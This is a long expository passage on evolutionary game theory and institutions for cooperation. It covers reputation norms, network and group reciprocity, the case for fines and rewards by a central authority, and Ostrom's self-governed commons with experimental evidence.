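Nowak and Sigmund's original model used a rule called image scoring, under which observers think well of anyone who helped and badly of anyone who didn't. *Social norms and group-bounded indirect reciprocity* reviews later work showing that cooperation under this rule isn't stable once players make mistakes. Suppose Ann tries to help somebody and fails. Observers now think badly of her, so Ben refuses to help her, and they then think badly of Ben too. Ben would have protected his reputation by helping Ann, so players have a reason to help even defectors.

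Better rules require observers to know more. *Exact conditions for evolutionary stability in indirect reciprocity under noise* (Glynatsi, Hilbe and Murase, 2025) sorts these rules, or norms, by the information they use. Under a first-order norm, observers judge donors by their action alone. A second-order norm also uses the recipient's reputation, so observers can distinguish a justified refusal from an unjustified one. A third-order norm adds the donor's previous reputation.

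If a reputation is either good or bad, there are 4,096 possible norms of third order or lower. Hisashi Ohtsuki and Yoh Iwasa searched them and found only eight that sustain a high level of cooperation and resist both defectors and other rare strategies, as *Local reputation, local selection, and the leading eight norms* recounts. These "leading eight" agree on most cases:

| Donor | Recipient | What the donor should do | Donor's reputation after helping | Donor's reputation after refusing |
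|---|---|---|---|---|
| Good | Good | Help | Good | Bad |
| Good | Bad | Refuse | Norms differ | Good |
| Bad | Good | Help | Good | Bad |
| Bad | Bad | Norms differ | Norms differ | Norms differ |

All eight norms let a good player refuse to help a bad one without losing their good reputation. They also let a bad player regain a good reputation by helping a good one. Glynatsi and colleagues think human behaviour largely fits these principles, although the evidence is mixed on whether people regard a refusal to help a bad player as justified.

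Their equations also show that when mistakes are very rare, a good reputation is worth exactly b under all eight norms. Suppose a good player refuses to help another good player, which saves c but leaves the refuser with a bad reputation. In each game a player is equally likely to be the donor or the recipient, so the refuser will on average be a recipient once before the next chance to donate, and will miss one benefit of b. At that next chance the refuser helps, as a good player would also have done, and regains a good reputation. Since b is greater than c, refusing leaves the player worse off on average.

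This assumes that everyone knows everyone else's reputation. If a donor knows a recipient's reputation only with probability q, and helps when it is unknown, the expected loss falls to qb. Helping is then the better choice when q > c/b, which is Nowak's rule.

Information can also be lost earlier, when nobody observes an action and the player's reputation stays as it was. *Incomplete Reputation Information and Punishment in Indirect Reciprocity* (2025) separates this case from one in which a donor can't look up a reputation. If dealings continue indefinitely, unobserved actions do less damage. Suppose that observers notice half of all moves. A refusal then harms a player's reputation only half the time, but a player with a bad reputation needs two chances to donate, on average, to repair it and misses two benefits while waiting. So the expected loss is still b. Nakamura and Masuda (2011),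 in *Indirect Reciprocity under Incomplete Observation*, consider observers who may not know the reputations of the people they are judging. Without that information, an observer can't tell whether a refusal was justified.

### When observers disagree

The results for the leading eight depend on reputations being public, meaning that everyone holds the same opinion of a given player at any moment. When people judge for themselves and sometimes make mistakes, one disagreement can lead to others.

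Suppose Ann thinks Carl is good, Ben thinks he is bad, and both watch Dora decide whether to help him. Under the norm called Stern Judging, observers approve of helping good players and refusing to help bad ones, and disapprove of the reverse. If Dora helps Carl, only Ann approves, and if she refuses, only Ben does, so either way they now disagree about Dora as well. Under the more lenient norm called Simple Standing, observers accept any treatment of a bad player, so Ann and Ben both approve if Dora helps and disagree only if she refuses.

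*Quantitative assessment can stabilize indirect reciprocity under imperfect information* describes how private judgements can split a population into subgroups that cooperate little or not at all with one another. As a remedy, it proposes grading reputations more finely than just good or bad.

Public reputations avoid the problem, but somebody has to keep them consistent. *The evolution of indirect reciprocity under action and assessment generosity* describes the record-keeper in Ohtsuki and Iwasa's framework as a central authority that notes everyone's behaviour and assigns reputations. This record-keeper is much weaker than a court, because it imposes no fines and leaves the decision to help with the players, but its judgements still determine who receives help. Indirect reciprocity therefore gives less support than direct reciprocity to the claim that cooperation needs no central body.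 Two people who meet repeatedly can rely on their own memories, but a large population needs some way to agree about people most of its members have never met.

### Clusters on a network

In the remaining two mechanisms, cooperators help unconditionally, so they need no memory or information about others. The structure of the population protects them.

In network reciprocity, individuals occupy the points of a fixed network and interact only with their neighbours. For each neighbour, a cooperator gives up c so that the neighbour receives b. Offspring appear next to their parent, and imitators next to the individual they copy, so cooperators form clusters and help one another. In *A simple rule for the evolution of cooperation on graphs*, Ohtsuki, Hauert and colleagues (2006) found that selection favours cooperators if b/c > k, where k is the average number of neighbours.

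In their main model, a random individual dies and the neighbours compete for the empty place, with chances proportional to their fitness. A cooperator and a defector who both border that place each have k − 1 other neighbours. Under weak selection, the cooperator has on average one more cooperator among these neighbours than the defector, which is worth b. But the cooperator loses c by helping each of its k neighbours. Its average payoff is therefore higher than the defector's by b − ck, which is positive when b/c > k.

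The result depends on the order of events. Suppose instead that an individual first reproduces, with a chance proportional to its fitness, and its offspring then replaces a random neighbour. The cooperator and the defector on either side of a boundary now compete directly. The cooperator still has one more cooperator among its other neighbours than the defector does, but the defector's neighbours also include this cooperator. Both therefore receive the same number of benefits, and only the cooperator gives up fitness to help, so selection never favours cooperation.

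| How strategies replace one another | Condition | On a ring with two neighbours each |
|---|---|---|
| A random individual dies and the neighbours compete for its place | b/c > k | b/c > 2 |
| A random individual keeps its strategy or copies a neighbour's, in proportion to fitness | b/c > k + 2 | b/c > 4 |
| An individual reproduces in proportion to fitness and its offspring replaces a random neighbour | None | Never |

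With b = 3 and c = 1, cooperation on a ring can succeed only under the first process. The rule b/c > k therefore applies to only one of several processes by which strategies can spread, and anyone using it needs to know which process operates in the population they are studying.

The derivation also assumes weak selection and a population much larger than k. In simulations with 100 and 500 individuals, Ohtsuki and colleagues found that b/c > k was necessary but not quite sufficient, though it came closer to being sufficient in the larger population. Under the general version of the condition, Axelrod's payoffs correspond to a b/c ratio of 2.33, so cooperation would fail on any network where everyone has three or more neighbours.

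### Experiments with people on fixed networks

Two groups of researchers tested network reciprocity on people and reached opposite conclusions. The larger experiment, by Gracia-Lázaro, Ferrer and colleagues (2012) in *Heterogeneous networks do not promote cooperation when humans play a Prisoner's Dilemma*, had 1,229 participants. The researchers put 625 of them on a lattice with four neighbours each and 604 on an irregular network with between two and 16 neighbours each. In each round, everyone chose a single move to play against all their neighbours. Players earned 7 when both cooperated, 10 for defecting against a cooperator, and nothing when facing a defector.

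Cooperation started at about 60 per cent on both networks, dropped quickly to about 40 per cent and settled near 30 per cent. When the same people played with neighbours who changed every round, cooperation was low from the start. Gracia-Lázaro and colleagues concluded that the network made no difference.

They also found a likely reason. In the theory, people copy neighbours who earn more. The participants could see what their neighbours earned, but those earnings didn't predict what the participants did next. People who had just cooperated were more likely to do so again if many of their neighbours had also cooperated. People who had just defected responded little to their neighbours, and if anything were less likely to cooperate when more neighbours did. *Human behavior in Prisoner's Dilemma experiments suppresses network reciprocity* (2012) modelled this "moody conditional cooperation"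 and found the same level of cooperation on very different networks as in a well-mixed population.

In *Static network structure can stabilize human cooperation* (2014), Rand, Nowak and colleagues argued that most earlier experiments had failed because their payoffs didn't satisfy b/c > k. One had used b/c = 3 with four neighbours. Rand's team first placed 109 Yale students on rings for 50 rounds, with b/c = 6 and two neighbours each. Cooperation stayed high when positions were fixed and declined when the researchers reshuffled them every round.

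They then recruited 1,163 people online for games of 15 rounds, testing every combination of b/c and k with each set to 2, 4 or 6. In the second half of the game, cooperation was stable where b/c was greater than k and kept falling elsewhere. Cooperators formed clusters only where b/c was greater than k, and defectors there no longer earned significantly more than cooperators. As before, cooperation declined when players were reshuffled, even with b/c above k. Because a higher b/c could encourage cooperation on any network, the researchers controlled for the ratio itself. Whether b/c exceeded k still made a difference to cooperation in the final round, though the evidence for this was weaker (P = 0.047).

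Low payoffs can't explain the result of Gracia-Lázaro and colleagues. Their payoffs correspond to a benefit-to-cost ratio (b/c) of 5.67 by Rand and colleagues' formula, well above the average number of neighbours (k) in the two networks, 4 and 3.13. Rand and colleagues reply that the experiment used each network only once, which gives two independent observations, and that its participants were high-school students, who may have experimented more. Such random switching breaks up clusters of cooperators. In Rand and colleagues' data, cooperators surrounded by cooperators switched to defection 5.1 per cent of the time where b/c was above k, and 14.1 per cent of the time elsewhere.

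Rand and colleagues ran 48 online sessions, but these averaged only 24 people and used only rings. Gracia-Lázaro and colleagues used large and varied networks, but didn't repeat the experiment. Together, the studies show that a fixed network can stabilise human cooperation in some conditions, and that meeting the inequality doesn't guarantee it.

The positive result also leaves in doubt the theory's account of how strategies spread. If people copied their neighbours as in the imitation model, the condition would be b/c > k + 2, which only one of the three successful combinations satisfies. Rand and colleagues suggest that people may instead keep cooperating as long as they don't lose by it. When b/c exceeds k, one cooperating neighbour is enough to cover the whole cost of cooperating, so this behaviour would produce the same threshold without anyone copying a neighbour.

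Letting people choose their neighbours has a clearer effect. Rand, Arbesman and Christakis (2011) found in *Dynamic Social Networks Promote Cooperation in Experiments with Humans* that cooperation stayed high when participants could often change their connections, and failed when they rarely could. Participants tended to drop defectors and connect to cooperators. Taylor and Nowak regard this choice as a form of direct reciprocity, because cooperators keep their partners for longer.

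### Competition between groups

In group selection, defectors do better than cooperators within each group, but groups of cooperators do better than groups of defectors. Traulsen and Nowak (2006), in *Evolution of cooperation by multilevel selection*, model a population divided into groups whose members interact only with one another. Individuals who do better in these interactions have more offspring, who join their parent's group. A group that reaches its maximum size n occasionally splits in two, and a random group then dies out, so the number of groups stays at m. Cooperative groups grow faster and split more often.

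For cooperation to take over, a lone cooperator's descendants have to fill its group, and that group's descendants then have to replace all the others. If splitting is rare, the probability of the whole sequence is the product of two probabilities. With s as the strength of selection, assumed to be small, these are

$$\frac{1}{n}\left[1-\frac{s}{2}\bigl(b+c(n-1)\bigr)\right]\quad\text{and}\quad\frac{1}{m}\left[1+\frac{s}{2}(b-c)(m-1)\right]$$

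The minus sign reflects the cooperator's disadvantage inside the group, and the plus sign reflects a cooperative group's advantage over other groups. The product exceeds the neutral benchmark, 1/(nm), when b/c > 1 + n/(m − 2). When there are many groups, this is close to the simpler condition b/c > 1 + n/m. With b/c = 3 and groups of up to ten, the exact condition holds for more than seven groups and the simpler one for more than five.

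Migration makes the condition harder to meet because it lets defectors into cooperative groups. If each group receives an average of μ migrants during its lifetime, the condition becomes b/c > 1 + μ + n/m. At b/c = 3, an average of two migrants per group rules out cooperation, however many groups there are.

Biologists disagree about whether group selection is a separate mechanism. The group condition is identical to Hamilton's rule if relatedness equals m/(m + n). Laurent Lehmann and colleagues rederived the result with inclusive fitness theory, which counts an act's effects on others in proportion to their relatedness to the actor, and concluded that group selection and kin selection are the same process. Their argument relies on a broad meaning of relatedness, which covers any tendency for individuals who interact to share a strategy. Dividing a population into groups creates that tendency,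 because offspring share their parent's strategy and join its group.

Taylor and Nowak use "kin selection" only for interactions between genetic relatives. They note that kin selection can work in a well-mixed population, without any groups, if individuals recognise their relatives. Groups can also compete when their members are unrelated and learn their behaviour from one another. In their view, inclusive fitness is a method of calculation, so getting the same answer with it doesn't show that the cause is the same. They add that Lehmann and colleagues had rederived the result only for the donation game, not for general payoffs. Nowak later went further, and Discover's *The Cooperation Instinct* reports his view that kinship and inclusive fitness matter much less than biologists had thought.

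The two sides disagree about what to call the cause, but for the donation game they predict the same outcome from the same inequality, so testing the threshold could not settle the disagreement. Taylor and Nowak's narrower terms are more informative about human institutions, where groups can compete and copy one another's practices even if their members are unrelated.

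## The case for a central enforcer

Each of Nowak's conditions depends on a feature of the population, such as kinship, repeated meetings or known reputations. A large group of strangers who deal with one another only once may have none of these. Thomas Hobbes and Garrett Hardin argued that people in that position need an authority that penalizes defection.

In *Leviathan* (1651), Hobbes argues that where nobody can enforce an agreement, whoever keeps their side first has no assurance that the other will follow. Even someone willing to cooperate therefore has reason to hold back, so the argument does not depend on everyone preferring to defect. An authority that punishes breaches removes this reason, which gives people a motive to agree to set one up.

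Hardin made a similar case in *The Tragedy of the Commons* (1968). A herder who puts another animal on a shared pasture gets its whole value and suffers only a fraction of the harm from the overgrazing it causes, so every herder keeps adding animals until the pasture is ruined. He rejected appeals to conscience on evolutionary grounds, arguing that people who ignore them gain an advantage over people who hold back, so conscience dies out. His remedy was "mutual coercion, mutually agreed upon", in which he included taxes and parking fines as well as outright bans.

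Models of fines and rewards can show that a central authority is enough to produce cooperation. Showing that large groups need one also requires explaining why reciprocity fails in them.

### Why reciprocity weakens as groups grow

In 1988, Robert Boyd and Peter Richerson showed that reciprocity becomes much harder to sustain as groups grow, which is one reason to want a central enforcer. A player who stops contributing to a common pool in order to punish defectors also hurts the other contributors, so each player has to decide how many defectors to tolerate.

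Suppose that reciprocators cooperate in the first round and continue only while everyone else does. They play the version of the public goods game in which each contribution goes to the other players, with r = 3, c = 1 and w = 0.9. A reciprocator earns 1 less than a defector would in the first round. If all N − 1 others are reciprocators too, it then earns 2 in each later round, of which there are nine on average. If even one of them is a defector, cooperation ends after the first round. When groups form at random and reciprocators make up a share x of the population, they do better than defectors if

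$$18\,x^{N-1}>1$$

| Group size | Share of reciprocators needed |
|---|---|
| 2 | 6% |
| 5 | 49% |
| 10 | 73% |
| 20 | 86% |
| 50 | 94% |

Clustering also helps less in larger groups. When individuals interact in pairs, rare reciprocators can spread if about 5 per cent of their interactions are with one another. In groups of ten, each of a reciprocator's partners must have about a one-in-three chance of being another reciprocator. By Hamilton's rule, unconditional cooperators would also succeed with that much clustering, so reciprocity adds almost nothing.

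More tolerant players fare no better. If they keep cooperating despite one defector, a lone defector in a group of five earns 3 per round while each cooperator earns 1.25, so defectors spread. Strict players can't survive mistakes, which are more frequent in larger groups. If each player defects by accident in 1 per cent of rounds, an accident happens about once every 50 rounds in a pair, but every two or three rounds in a group of 50.

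This is a strong argument against reciprocity when players can respond to a defector only by ceasing to contribute. It does not cover groups whose members can single out the defector, for instance by refusing them private help or penalizing them. So a group doesn't necessarily need a central authority just because it is large.

### How large a fine has to be

An outside authority changes the defector's payoff directly. When all N players share the pool, defecting gains a player c(1 − r/N), so a fine f that the authority imposes on defectors with probability p deters a self-interested player if

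$$pf>c\left(1-\frac{r}{N}\right)$$

With N = 5, r = 3 and c = 1, the right-hand side is 0.4. The fine must therefore exceed 0.4 if the authority catches every defector, 0.8 if it catches half of them, and 4 if it catches one in ten.

The condition contains neither w nor q, so the fine works on strangers who meet once and know nothing about one another. The gain from defecting rises with group size, from 0.4 with five players to 0.94 with 50, but it can never exceed c. An authority that catches half of all defectors can therefore deter them in a group of any size with a fine of 2. Reciprocity has no comparable ceiling, which is the best argument for a central enforcer in large populations. However, the authority must keep catching the same fraction of defectors, so its work grows with the population.

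Since only the product pf matters, a high fine f can make up for a low chance p of being caught. Raising the fine may also cost less than inspecting more often. But a defector can lose only what they have, and a larger fine does more harm when an innocent player is punished. Whether rare, heavy fines work also depends on how players learn. Someone who copies the highest earner of the last round will usually be copying a defector who wasn't caught.

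### A limited budget leaves two stable outcomes

So far the authority can fine any number of defectors. Suppose instead that it can impose fines worth 1 in total on a group of five, and that it divides them equally among the defectors. Defecting still gains a player 0.4:

| Defectors in the group | 1 | 2 | 3 | 4 | 5 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Fine for each | 1 | 0.5 | 0.33 | 0.25 | 0.2 |
| Does the fine deter? | Yes | Yes | No | No | No |

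If everyone cooperates, a player who switches to defection pays the whole fine and ends up worse off. If everyone defects, each player pays only 0.2, and switching to cooperation would save that 0.2 but lose 0.4. Both outcomes are stable under the same authority with the same budget, so the result depends on how the group starts.

Chen, Sasaki and colleagues (2015), in *First carrot, then stick*, analyse this case for a large population from which groups form at random. If the authority has a budget B for each group and a share x of the population cooperates, a defector can expect a fine of

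$$\frac{B}{N}\left(1+x+x^2+\dots+x^{N-1}\right)$$

when each unit the authority spends costs the defector one unit. With B = 1 and N = 5, this equals 0.4 when x is about 52 per cent. Above that level cooperation spreads to everyone, and below it defection does.

Any budget between 0.4 and 2 allows two stable outcomes. A budget below 0.4 can't deter even a lone defector, while one above 2 deters all five players at once. An authority therefore needs five times the budget to establish cooperation among defectors as to protect it among cooperators, and in a group of N it needs N times the budget. Sasaki, Brännström and colleagues (2012), in *The take-it-or-leave-it option allows small penalties to overcome social dilemmas*, call universal defection a social trap, because the authority can escape it only at a high and possibly prohibitive cost.

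Sasaki and colleagues find the same trap when the authority puts the whole fine on one randomly chosen defector instead of dividing it among all of them, since each defector's risk still falls as the number of defectors rises. An authority could avoid the trap by publishing the order in which it will fine people. The player at the top of the list would face the whole fine for defecting, whatever the others did, and so would cooperate. The next player, expecting this, would be in the same position, and so on down the list. In the example, a budget just above 0.4 would be enough. But players would have to work out what those above them will do, which is much more demanding than copying a successful neighbour.

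### Rewards against fines

Paying each cooperator 0.4 closes the same gap as fining each defector 0.4. If a fine costs the authority as much as it takes from the defector, the two policies differ only in how many people they have to reach:

| Cooperators in a group of five | 0 | 1 | 2 | 3 | 4 | 5 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Cost of rewarding every cooperator | 0 | 0.4 | 0.8 | 1.2 | 1.6 | 2.0 |
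| Cost of fining every defector | 2.0 | 1.6 | 1.2 | 0.8 | 0.4 | 0 |

Rewards become more expensive as more people cooperate, while fines become cheaper. Chen and colleagues take an example from the sociologist Pamela Oliver. An arts fund that needs gifts from only 5 per cent of the population can print the donors' names in a programme, but it would be absurd to punish the other 95 per cent.

A fixed budget for rewards also leads to a different outcome from a fixed budget for fines. If the authority divides a total reward of 1 among the cooperators, a lone cooperator gets all of it, so cooperation can always start. Each cooperator's share shrinks as cooperation spreads, and when cooperators make up about 48 per cent of the population, the share no longer covers the 0.4 each gives up. The population settles at that mixture wherever it began, so it can't get trapped in defection, but it can't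 reach full cooperation on this budget either.

Chen and colleagues looked for the best way to combine rewards and fines. They let the authority divide its budget between them in any proportion, and change the proportion as cooperation spreads. The defectors' advantage is linear in the share of the budget that goes to rewards, so no mixture outperforms the better of the two pure policies. The authority should spend everything on rewards while cooperators are rare, and everything on fines once they are common. If rewards and fines are equally effective per unit spent, it should switch when half the population cooperates, whatever the size of the budget or the value of r. If fines are more effective, it should switch earlier.

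In the example, either policy alone needs a budget of 2 to turn universal defection into universal cooperation, but switching from one to the other lowers this to 1.04. The combined policy is weakest at the moment of the switch, when a budget of B for five players gives each targeted player an expected 0.39B, and a budget of 1.04 is enough even then.

The saving is much larger when the authority must restore full cooperation after a single defector appears. With rewards alone, it must keep paying everyone in order to influence one person. In simulations with 10,000 individuals, Chen and colleagues found that rewards alone cost 1,000 to 100,000 times as much as fines or the combined policy.

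They found the same advantage on a square lattice, where each player interacts with four neighbours and the authority chooses between rewards and fines separately for each neighbourhood. Rewards first produced scattered clusters of cooperators. Once a cluster was dense enough, the switch to fines made it grow until no defectors were left. An authority that used local information established cooperation more easily than one that used only the population average. The results held when players or the authority made some mistakes.

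Experiments only partly support this advice. Chen and colleagues review studies of people who could reward or punish one another, or who had a team leader with that power. Participants tended to start with rewards and switch to punishment, but they switched when contributions were falling, whereas the model recommends switching when contributions have risen. In several experiments, punishment was also better than rewards at preventing complete free-riding, the situation in which the model favours rewards. Chen and colleagues leave open whether participants were making a mistake or responding to something missing from the model. The rewards and punishments came from peers or leaders with their own stake in the game, so the studies are an imperfect test of a policy for an outside authority.

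The wider evidence doesn't settle whether rewards or punishments are more effective. *Exploring individual and organizational factors influencing cooperation in commons* cites two meta-analyses in which both increased cooperation, and individual studies with conflicting results about which increased it more. Part of the conflict may come from how success is measured, because rewards tend to leave groups with higher payoffs even where punishment produces more cooperation.

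### A right to stay out

Hobbes based authority on a social contract, and Hardin wanted coercion that people had agreed to. Sasaki and colleagues model this consent by letting players choose whether to join the game. Those who join pay an entrance fee and accept the authority's fines, while those who stay out earn nothing and pay nothing.

Contributions again go only to the other participants, so a player gains c by defecting. With groups of five, r = 3, c = 1 and an entrance fee of 0.5, each participant earns 1.5 if everyone cooperates and −0.5 if everyone defects, before any fines. To get out of universal defection, the authority needs a budget of more than 1 per player if participation is compulsory, but only slightly more than 0.2 if players may stay out. In general, letting players stay out cuts the required budget per player from c to c/N.

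When players can stay out, universal defection is no longer stable, because defectors who earn −0.5 from one another do better by leaving. Once most players have left, a few cooperators who meet can earn 1.5 each, and others copy them. Without fines, defectors would then return to exploit the cooperators, and the cycle would repeat indefinitely. A budget for fines of just above 0.2 per player stops this cycle. In a group of five where everyone else cooperates, a lone defector faces the entire fine of slightly more than 1, which exceeds the gain from defecting. Cooperators may fail many times before they take over the whole population, but once they do, they stay.

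Voluntary participation helps rewards much less. Full cooperation still requires a budget of 1 per player, because rewards have to go to every cooperator at once.

This result has two limits. Even with a low budget, the population may swing violently between cooperation, defection and abstention, and can take a long time to settle. The result also requires that staying out protects people from defectors, as it does when a merchant declines to join a trading venture. People can't avoid the damage from a polluted river that way.

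In an experiment reported in *Exit, Punishment and Rewards in Commons Dilemmas* (Bravo and Squazzoni, 2013), however, rewards increased cooperation more than punishment did when participation was voluntary, although punishment had the stronger effect when each was used by itself. Bravo and Squazzoni suggest that combining rewards with a way out leads people to expect better behaviour from others. The players in the model have no such expectations, since they only copy those who earn more. The experiment doesn't contradict the calculation of the minimum fine, but it counts against using that calculation to choose between fines and rewards for people.

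Sasaki and colleagues explicitly assume that a "Leviathan-like authority exists". Everyone who joins has to pay for it, and it never fines cooperators. The model therefore shows what a group could gain by submitting to such an authority, but not whether its members would pay for one voluntarily.

### Incentives for people who already punish

Most of these models contain only cooperators, defectors and an authority, although members of many groups already punish or reward one another. *Co-evolution of social reward and punishment under institutional interventions* (Nguyen, Huynh and colleagues, 2026) adds two types of cooperator who do this. Peer punishers give up some of their own payoff to reduce a defector's, and rewarders do so to increase a cooperator's. An outside institution can then reward or fine any of the types, including the punishers, whom it might regard as vigilantes.

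In the main simulations, 10,000 players on a square lattice play the Prisoner's Dilemma with Axelrod's payoffs, and the institution adds or subtracts 1 point per interaction for the player types it targets. This institution is weak. A defector fined 1 point still earns 4 against a cooperator, compared with 3 for cooperating, so much of the deterrence has to come from the players.

Rewarding plain cooperators did not change the level of cooperation. The most effective policies rewarded punishers, either alone or together with rewarders. This is probably because rewarding plain cooperators helps them compete with both defectors and punishers, and punishers bear the cost of suppressing defection. Rewarding punishers offsets that cost.

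When the institution used fines, only fines on defectors increased cooperation. Fining punishers reduced it almost to zero, below the level with no institution. An authority that suppresses private enforcement without replacing it can therefore produce less cooperation than having no authority.

These differences appeared only when private penalties were strong and took little from the punisher's own payoff. When punishing reduced the punisher's payoff by 0.6, a penalty of 0.4 or 1 was too small, and cooperation died out under every policy. The choice of policy began to matter with a penalty of 3, which left a defector with a payoff of only 2 against a punisher. Even then, the best policy of fines preserved less than a third of the initial cooperation, and defectors survived throughout the range that Nguyen and colleagues tested. In their well-mixed model, a small reward for punishers made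 a population of punishers stable, but universal defection remained stable too.

Nguyen and colleagues also measured welfare, the total payoff of all players minus the institution's costs. Punishers did the most for cooperation, but punishment reduces the payoffs of both the punisher and the defector. Rewarders did less for cooperation but more for welfare, because in most of the simulations a reward was worth more than it cost to give. An authority that tries to maximize cooperation can therefore leave people worse off than one that accepts some defection.

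### Incentives when players misread payoffs

In a population that learns by copying, the authority influences players only through the payoffs they see, and they may see those payoffs wrongly. *Efficiency of cooperation incentives in evolutionary population games under payoff-observation errors* (Wang, Yin and colleagues, 2026) studies these errors in the donation game, for a large well-mixed population under weak selection. The institution rewards each cooperator with vu and fines each defector (1 − v)u, which shifts the payoff difference by u in favour of cooperators. Because the institution has no fixed budget to divide, there is a single threshold when players make no errors, and cooperation takes over when u is greater than c, the payoff a cooperator gives up to help.

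Wang and colleagues then assume that cooperators understate defectors' payoffs by a fraction α, and that defectors understate cooperators' payoffs by a fraction β. (A negative fraction means that they overstate them.) The errors are constant and unintended. Cooperation can spread when it is rare if

$$u>\frac{(2-\beta)c}{2-\alpha+v(\alpha-\beta)}$$

and it can resist defectors once everyone cooperates if

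$$u>\frac{(2-\beta)c-(\alpha-\beta)b}{2-\alpha+v(\alpha-\beta)}$$

With b = 2, c = 1 and incentives divided equally between rewards and fines, the thresholds are:

| Errors | To spread when rare | To last once universal | Between the two thresholds |
|---|---|---|---|
| α = β | 1 | 1 | — |
| α = 0.5, β = 0.1 | 1.12 | 0.65 | Two stable outcomes |
| α = 0.5, β = 0.7 | 0.93 | 1.21 | Stable mixture |

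In the middle row, cooperators see only half of what defectors earn. This protects established cooperation, because defection looks less profitable than it is. But it also makes cooperation harder to start. When nearly everyone defects, defectors receive no help and their payoffs consist of fines, and cooperators see only half of those fines. Misreading can therefore make the outcome depend on history, as a limited budget does.

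Wang and colleagues also calculate that, without errors, the cheapest incentive is 2c, twice the minimum. An incentive just above c works so slowly that the institution has to pay it for a very long time, while a much larger one costs too much at each moment. This result depends on their measure of cost, the square of spending added up over time. For a constant incentive u, the total is proportional to u²/(u − c), which is lowest at u = 2c. If they had added up spending itself, the total would be proportional to u/(u − c), and a larger incentive would always be cheaper.

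Errors lower the cost of the best policy only under certain conditions. The saving is greatest when cooperators think that defectors earn nothing and defectors think that cooperators earn twice what they do, because these errors themselves encourage much of the cooperation that the institution would otherwise have to pay for. If both groups underestimate the other's payoffs by half, Wang and colleagues' formula gives a cost one-third higher than without errors, because players respond less to the incentives and the shift to cooperation takes longer. Wang and colleagues note that the best policy might also change if players could deliberately misreport what they earn.

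## The case for rules that members make and enforce themselves

An authority that fines people has to know whom to fine. The political economist Elinor Ostrom shows this with Hardin's pasture in *Reflections on the Commons*, the opening chapter of her book *Governing the Commons* (1990). In her example, two herders earn 10 each if both limit their herds and nothing if both overgraze. If only one overgrazes, that herder earns 11 and the other loses 1. A fine of 2 for overgrazing solves the problem if the authority never makes mistakes. It fails if the authority is right only 70 per cent of the time, so that it misses 30 per cent of overgrazers and fines 30 per cent of innocent herders. A herder whose neighbour holds back then expects 9.4 from holding back too and 9.6 from overgrazing. Both overgraze and lose 1.4 each on average, instead of the zero they would earn without the authority. With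 a fine of 2, the authority has to be right more than 75 per cent of the time. A larger fine lowers that figure, but never to 50 per cent.

Herders who share a pasture usually know more about one another's animals than a distant official does. Ostrom therefore treated self-government by the users as a third option, alongside no authority and outside authority.

### What lasting commons have in common

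In *Reformulating the Commons*, Ostrom defines a common-pool resource as one that is hard to keep people from using, and where whatever one person takes is no longer available to others. She compared communities that had managed such a resource for a long time, some for centuries, with others that had failed. The successful communities had rules that differed widely from one another, but she found eight "design principles" that most of these communities shared. Four of the principles are directly relevant to who should enforce cooperation.

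One of Ostrom's design principles for shared resources is that the people who monitor a resource are its users or answerable to them. Another is that sanctions are graduated, so a first offence brings a small penalty and repeated or serious offences bring larger ones. Ostrom thought that most users are willing to follow a rule as long as they believe that others follow it too. A small fine is enough to show an offender that somebody noticed and to reassure everyone else that the rule is in force. A heavy fine for someone who made a mistake or had a bad year could turn a cooperative member into a resentful one. Grim Trigger had a similar weakness in Axelrod's tournaments, because it never cooperated again after the other player defected once.

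Most users can also take part in changing the rules, so they can correct rules that do not suit local conditions. Finally, where a resource is part of a larger system, the governing bodies are nested. For instance, the farmers along one irrigation channel might settle their own disputes, while a body representing all the channels divides the water among them.

The remaining principles are clear boundaries, rules that fit local conditions, accessible ways to resolve conflicts, and a government that recognises the users' right to organise. The last principle means that Ostrom's communities still depended on central authority, because they needed the state to let them organise and sometimes to support them.

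### The fishers of Alanya

About 100 people fished the coastal waters of Alanya, in Turkey, mostly from boats with a crew of two or three. In the early 1970s they competed for the best spots, sometimes violently, which wasted time and fuel. Members of the local cooperative began to experiment with ways of sharing the spots, and after more than ten years they had a system that worked.

Each September the fishers list everyone with a licence and every usable location. The locations are spaced so that a net in one does not block the fish from reaching the next. The fishers draw lots for their starting places. Every day until January each boat moves one place to the east, and from January to May each moves one place to the west. Because the fish migrate along the coast, this gives every boat a fair turn at the good spots.

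The fishers also do most of the monitoring just by following the rotation. Someone whose turn it is to use a good spot will almost certainly be there early in the morning, so anyone who tries to take it will meet the person with the strongest reason to object. The other fishers support the rightful user because they will want the same support when their own turn comes. Ostrom reports that violations were few and that the fishers dealt with them easily in the local coffeehouse. The chance of detection is close to 1, so a mild penalty is enough to meet the condition for an effective fine.

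The state had a small part in this. National law gave cooperatives some jurisdiction over local arrangements, and each year the fishers deposited the signed list with the mayor and the police. But Ostrom argues that officials could not have designed the rotation without spending a long time fishing there.

One weakness was that the fishers controlled where each boat could go but not how many people could fish, and Ostrom classed their institution as fragile.

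### Agreements with and without fines

Field cases can't show which part of an arrangement sustains cooperation, because people who monitor one another also talk, trade and marry. In *Covenants with and without a Sword* (1992), Ostrom, Walker and Gardner separated the effects of talking and punishing in the laboratory. Eight people each had 25 tokens per round. A token in a private investment paid 5, while a token in the shared resource paid 23 minus a quarter of the total number of tokens invested there. The group gains most from the resource when members invest 36 tokens in it altogether. Self-interested players would invest 64 in total, because each ignores the loss to the others. They would get only about 40 per cent of the possible gain.

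Some groups could discuss a joint plan once or repeatedly, though nothing bound them to keep it. In others, players could pay a fee to fine another player. The average gains, as a share of the maximum, were:

| Condition | Before fees and fines | After fees and fines |
|---|---|---|
| Neither discussion nor fines | 21% | 21% |
| One discussion | 55% | 55% |
| Repeated discussion | 73% | 73% |
| Fines without discussion | 37% | 9% |
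| One discussion, with fines imposed by the researchers | 85% | 67% |
| One discussion, in groups that voted for fines | 93% | 90% |
| One discussion, in groups that voted against fines | 56% | 56% |

Gains more than doubled when players could talk, even without any enforcement, which is hard to explain if Hobbes was right that promises are worthless without it. Players who could fine one another but had no agreement did worse than players with neither, because they spent so much on fining one another. The groups that chose their own fines did best and hardly used them.

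The last comparison is weaker than the others because only a handful of groups faced the choice, and those that voted for fines may already have been more cooperative. The comparison between fines alone and fines after a discussion does not have this problem. It shows that the same power to punish is much more useful when people have agreed on what it is for.

### Who holds the power to punish

Larger groups often give the job of punishing to one person. Baldassarri and Grossman (2011), in *Centralized sanctioning and legitimate authority promote cooperation in humans*, tested whether it matters how that person is chosen. They had 1,543 Ugandan farmers from 50 producer cooperatives play a public goods game. In some groups, a single monitor could fine the other players. Some of these groups elected their monitor, and in others the researchers picked one at random. Having a monitor increased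 contributions, and farmers responded more to an elected monitor than to a randomly chosen one with the same powers.

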